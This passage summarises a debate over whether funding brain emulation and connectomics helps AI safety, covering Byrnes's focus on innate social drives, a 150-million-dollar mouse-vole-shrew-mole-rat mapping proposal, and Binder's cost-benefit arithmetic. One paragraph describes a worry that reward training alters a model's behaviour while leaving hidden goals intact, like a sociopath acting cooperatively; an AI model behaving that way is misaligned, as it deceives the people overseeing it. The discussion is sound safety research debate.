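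In the comments, one reader argued that emulation is a better route to safety than most because progress is easier to check. Ordinary scientists could test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, whereas nobody knows how to tell whether work on AI alignment is succeeding. Making people smarter would also be slow to test, because researchers would have to wait years for the children to grow up. Being easier to check is a real advantage, although realistic behaviour is a weak test of whether a copy learns as the original would.

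The same reader thought leaks from emulation research hardly mattered, because AI companies were improving their systems without help from neuroscience and would build superintelligence anyway if nobody stopped them. The author replied that there is little point in an emulation unless it can do something decisive that AI can't. The reader agreed that a human brain probably could. The author said that a successful project would then have put that ability into a computer at some earlier point, and AI companies could take it and train it further.

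This is a good reply if people want emulations for their abilities, but if they want them for their motives, an unfinished emulation might contain nothing that AI companies need. As AI improves, brain research has less to add to it, so emulation research does less harm. But emulated people also have less to do, because human-level work becomes cheap.

This reader also suggested funding emulation during a ban on AGI research. The author's objection that this would gradually weaken the ban is stronger for some projects than others. Finding out how synapses change could help someone build AGI, but better ways to preserve dead brains almost certainly wouldn't.

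Another commenter thought the essay was too optimistic about success, because people aren't perfectly aligned with each other and very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. A few emulations that made themselves far more intelligent than everyone else could therefore be dangerous even if they were perfect copies.

### Looking for the circuits behind kindness

Steven Byrnes accepts the essay's main point but still wants more money for connectomics, because he cares which part of the brain people understand first. If they understand how the cortex learns before they understand the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, they will be able to build AGI but won't know how to make it compassionate. Almost all the neuroscientists who are good with algorithms study the learning parts of the brain. They tend to ask how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned,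 while Byrnes wants to know what makes the brain send the signal.

Byrnes thinks many safety researchers publish ideas because safe AGI requires them, without noticing that any AGI requires them, so somebody would have discovered them before AGI anyway. In his view, research on human social instincts avoids this mistake, because nobody has to understand those instincts to build AGI. If safety researchers don't study them, we may still not understand them when AGI arrives.

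Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne made a similar argument in a proposal for IFP, a Washington think tank. AI companies already train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but Marblestone and Payne worry that this changes a model's behaviour without changing its hidden goals. They compare the result to a sociopath who acts cooperatively but feels no empathy. Mammals have several, sometimes competing, reward signals that lead them to bond, play and care for their young. A wiring diagram of the circuits that produce these signals might help researchers find better ways to reward AI.

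They asked the US government for 150 million dollars over five years to map five brains and publish the results:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs
- a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and more closely related to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies.

Comparing them should help researchers separate wiring that most mammals share from wiring that goes with a particular way of living together.

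The plan is very ambitious. It promises a complete mouse map by the end of its second year and assumes that mapping a brain could soon cost about 30 million dollars. Schons expects the first mouse map to take about five years and cost a few hundred million. Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops the kind of technology the project would use, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched E11 Bio. The results also might not apply to people. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

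The essay's concern about publishing a whole-brain map is that it would also include the cortex. A map limited to the hypothalamus and brainstem might provide much of the benefit Byrnes hopes for while revealing less that AI developers could use.

The author has a deeper doubt about whether studying reward circuits would work at all. Byrnes's research may be safe to publish because it avoids the question of how intelligence works. But the author thinks that avoiding this question may also make the research fail, because nobody can understand what an intelligent mind values without knowing whether those values would survive as it learned and changed itself. Byrnes thinks this standard is too high, since people don't demand such an understanding of the next generation before handing the world over to them. The author replies that the next generation will have human values because they are human,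 while somebody would have to work out how to put values into an AI.

### What would 100 million dollars do?

Binder estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent 100 million dollars on emulation. Suppose AGI is T years away, neuroscience is responsible for a fraction F of AI progress, and the world spends S dollars a year on the relevant neuroscience. An investment of I dollars then brings AGI forward by

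T × F × I/(S × T) = F × I/S years.

T cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes the investment a smaller share of the total. The table shows Binder's figures.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress due to neuroscience, F | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Investment as a share of one year's spending, I/S | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

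To estimate F, Binder reviewed the major innovations in deep learning and found that only two, the idea of a neural network and a type of network used for images, owed much to neuroscience. Both are from before 1990. Binder also reasoned that if neuroscience were much more useful than this, AI companies would be foolish not to fund it heavily. The high estimate allows for a surprise discovery about the brain. If each decade had a 20 per cent chance of a discovery that brought AGI forward by five years, AGI would arrive sooner by an average of one year per decade, or 10 per cent.

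This method's weakness is that it treats a dollar spent on emulation like any other dollar spent on neuroscience. The essay's author agrees that ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon, but worries about emulation research because it aims directly at copying what makes people intelligent. Nobody knows the real probability, but if spending 100 million dollars on emulation had even a 1 per cent chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, the average effect would be 18 days.

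Binder also expects the benefits to be very small, partly because emulations would be so expensive. Running one would cost about 40,000 dollars an hour. Since it would work at most five times as fast as a human, each hour's worth of human work would cost at least 8,000 dollars, compared with about 200 dollars for a senior professional. A current AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, roughly a millionth of what it would cost to have an emulation write it. Binder estimates that 1 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations, which would do the work of at most 250 people.

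Binder isn't convinced that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI, either. Researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and no human has ever lived as an emulation. An inaccurate copy could be "effectively drunk or insane". Drugs and small genetic differences already alter people's personalities, and making an emulation more intelligent, as the essay's author hopes, would be a far bigger change.

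The only case in which Binder thinks emulations might matter much is a global halt to AI development. By the calculation described earlier, the investment would raise the chance of having emulations before the halt collapsed by 0.3 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that emulations would be useful and a halt would happen. Binder then assumes that having them in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. The expected benefit is

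0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three chances in a million.

Binder calls bringing AGI forward by a day "essentially negligible", but the benefit of the investment is also tiny. The central estimate is that AGI would arrive 0.8 days sooner, or about 0.0021 years. If each extra year before AGI reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points, losing that time would add about three chances in a million of catastrophe, which would cancel the benefit. If an extra year of preparation is worth more than that, Binder's numbers imply that the investment would do slightly more harm than good. The numbers are too rough to settle the matter, but they don't show that the harm is small enough to ignore.

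### The facts in dispute

Eth, Byrnes, Binder and the essay's author all want the arrival of AGI to go well. Their advice differs largely because they disagree about facts or are guessing about things nobody has measured.

| Question | For a push | Against a push |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI developers use an unfinished emulation? | Hardly, because they are doing well without one | Yes, by enlarging and training its parts |
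| How fast would emulations think? | About 1,000 times human speed | At most five times, to begin with |
| Would small copying errors matter? | Brains tolerate small disturbances | Slight errors in how neurons change could alter personality |
| Could emulation be finished before AGI? | Perhaps, with a long halt | Very unlikely |

Byrnes and the author also disagree about how far away AGI is, which affects the case for connectomics. The author thinks it is more likely than not to take over 20 years. Byrnes thinks the opposite, though not by a wide margin. To illustrate the trade-off, the author said it wouldn't be worth shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years, but admitted that these figures might be unfair to Byrnes.

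Byrnes doesn't think anyone can delay AGI forever, because that would mean stopping basic AI research everywhere. He points out that it's still legal everywhere to do basic research that might lead to cheap new ways of enriching uranium. If AGI is coming sooner or later, he would accept a small risk of speeding it up in return for research that might make it safe. He says the benefit needed to justify that risk should be "high but not infinite". The author replied that grantmakers have often failed to tell which safety projects would speed up AI, so they should stay suspicious even of projects with good arguments behind them.

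A working mouse emulation would answer some of these questions by showing how much its builders had to understand, how well it tolerated errors, and whether AI developers could use its cortex. But the author thinks nobody should try to produce this kind of partial success.
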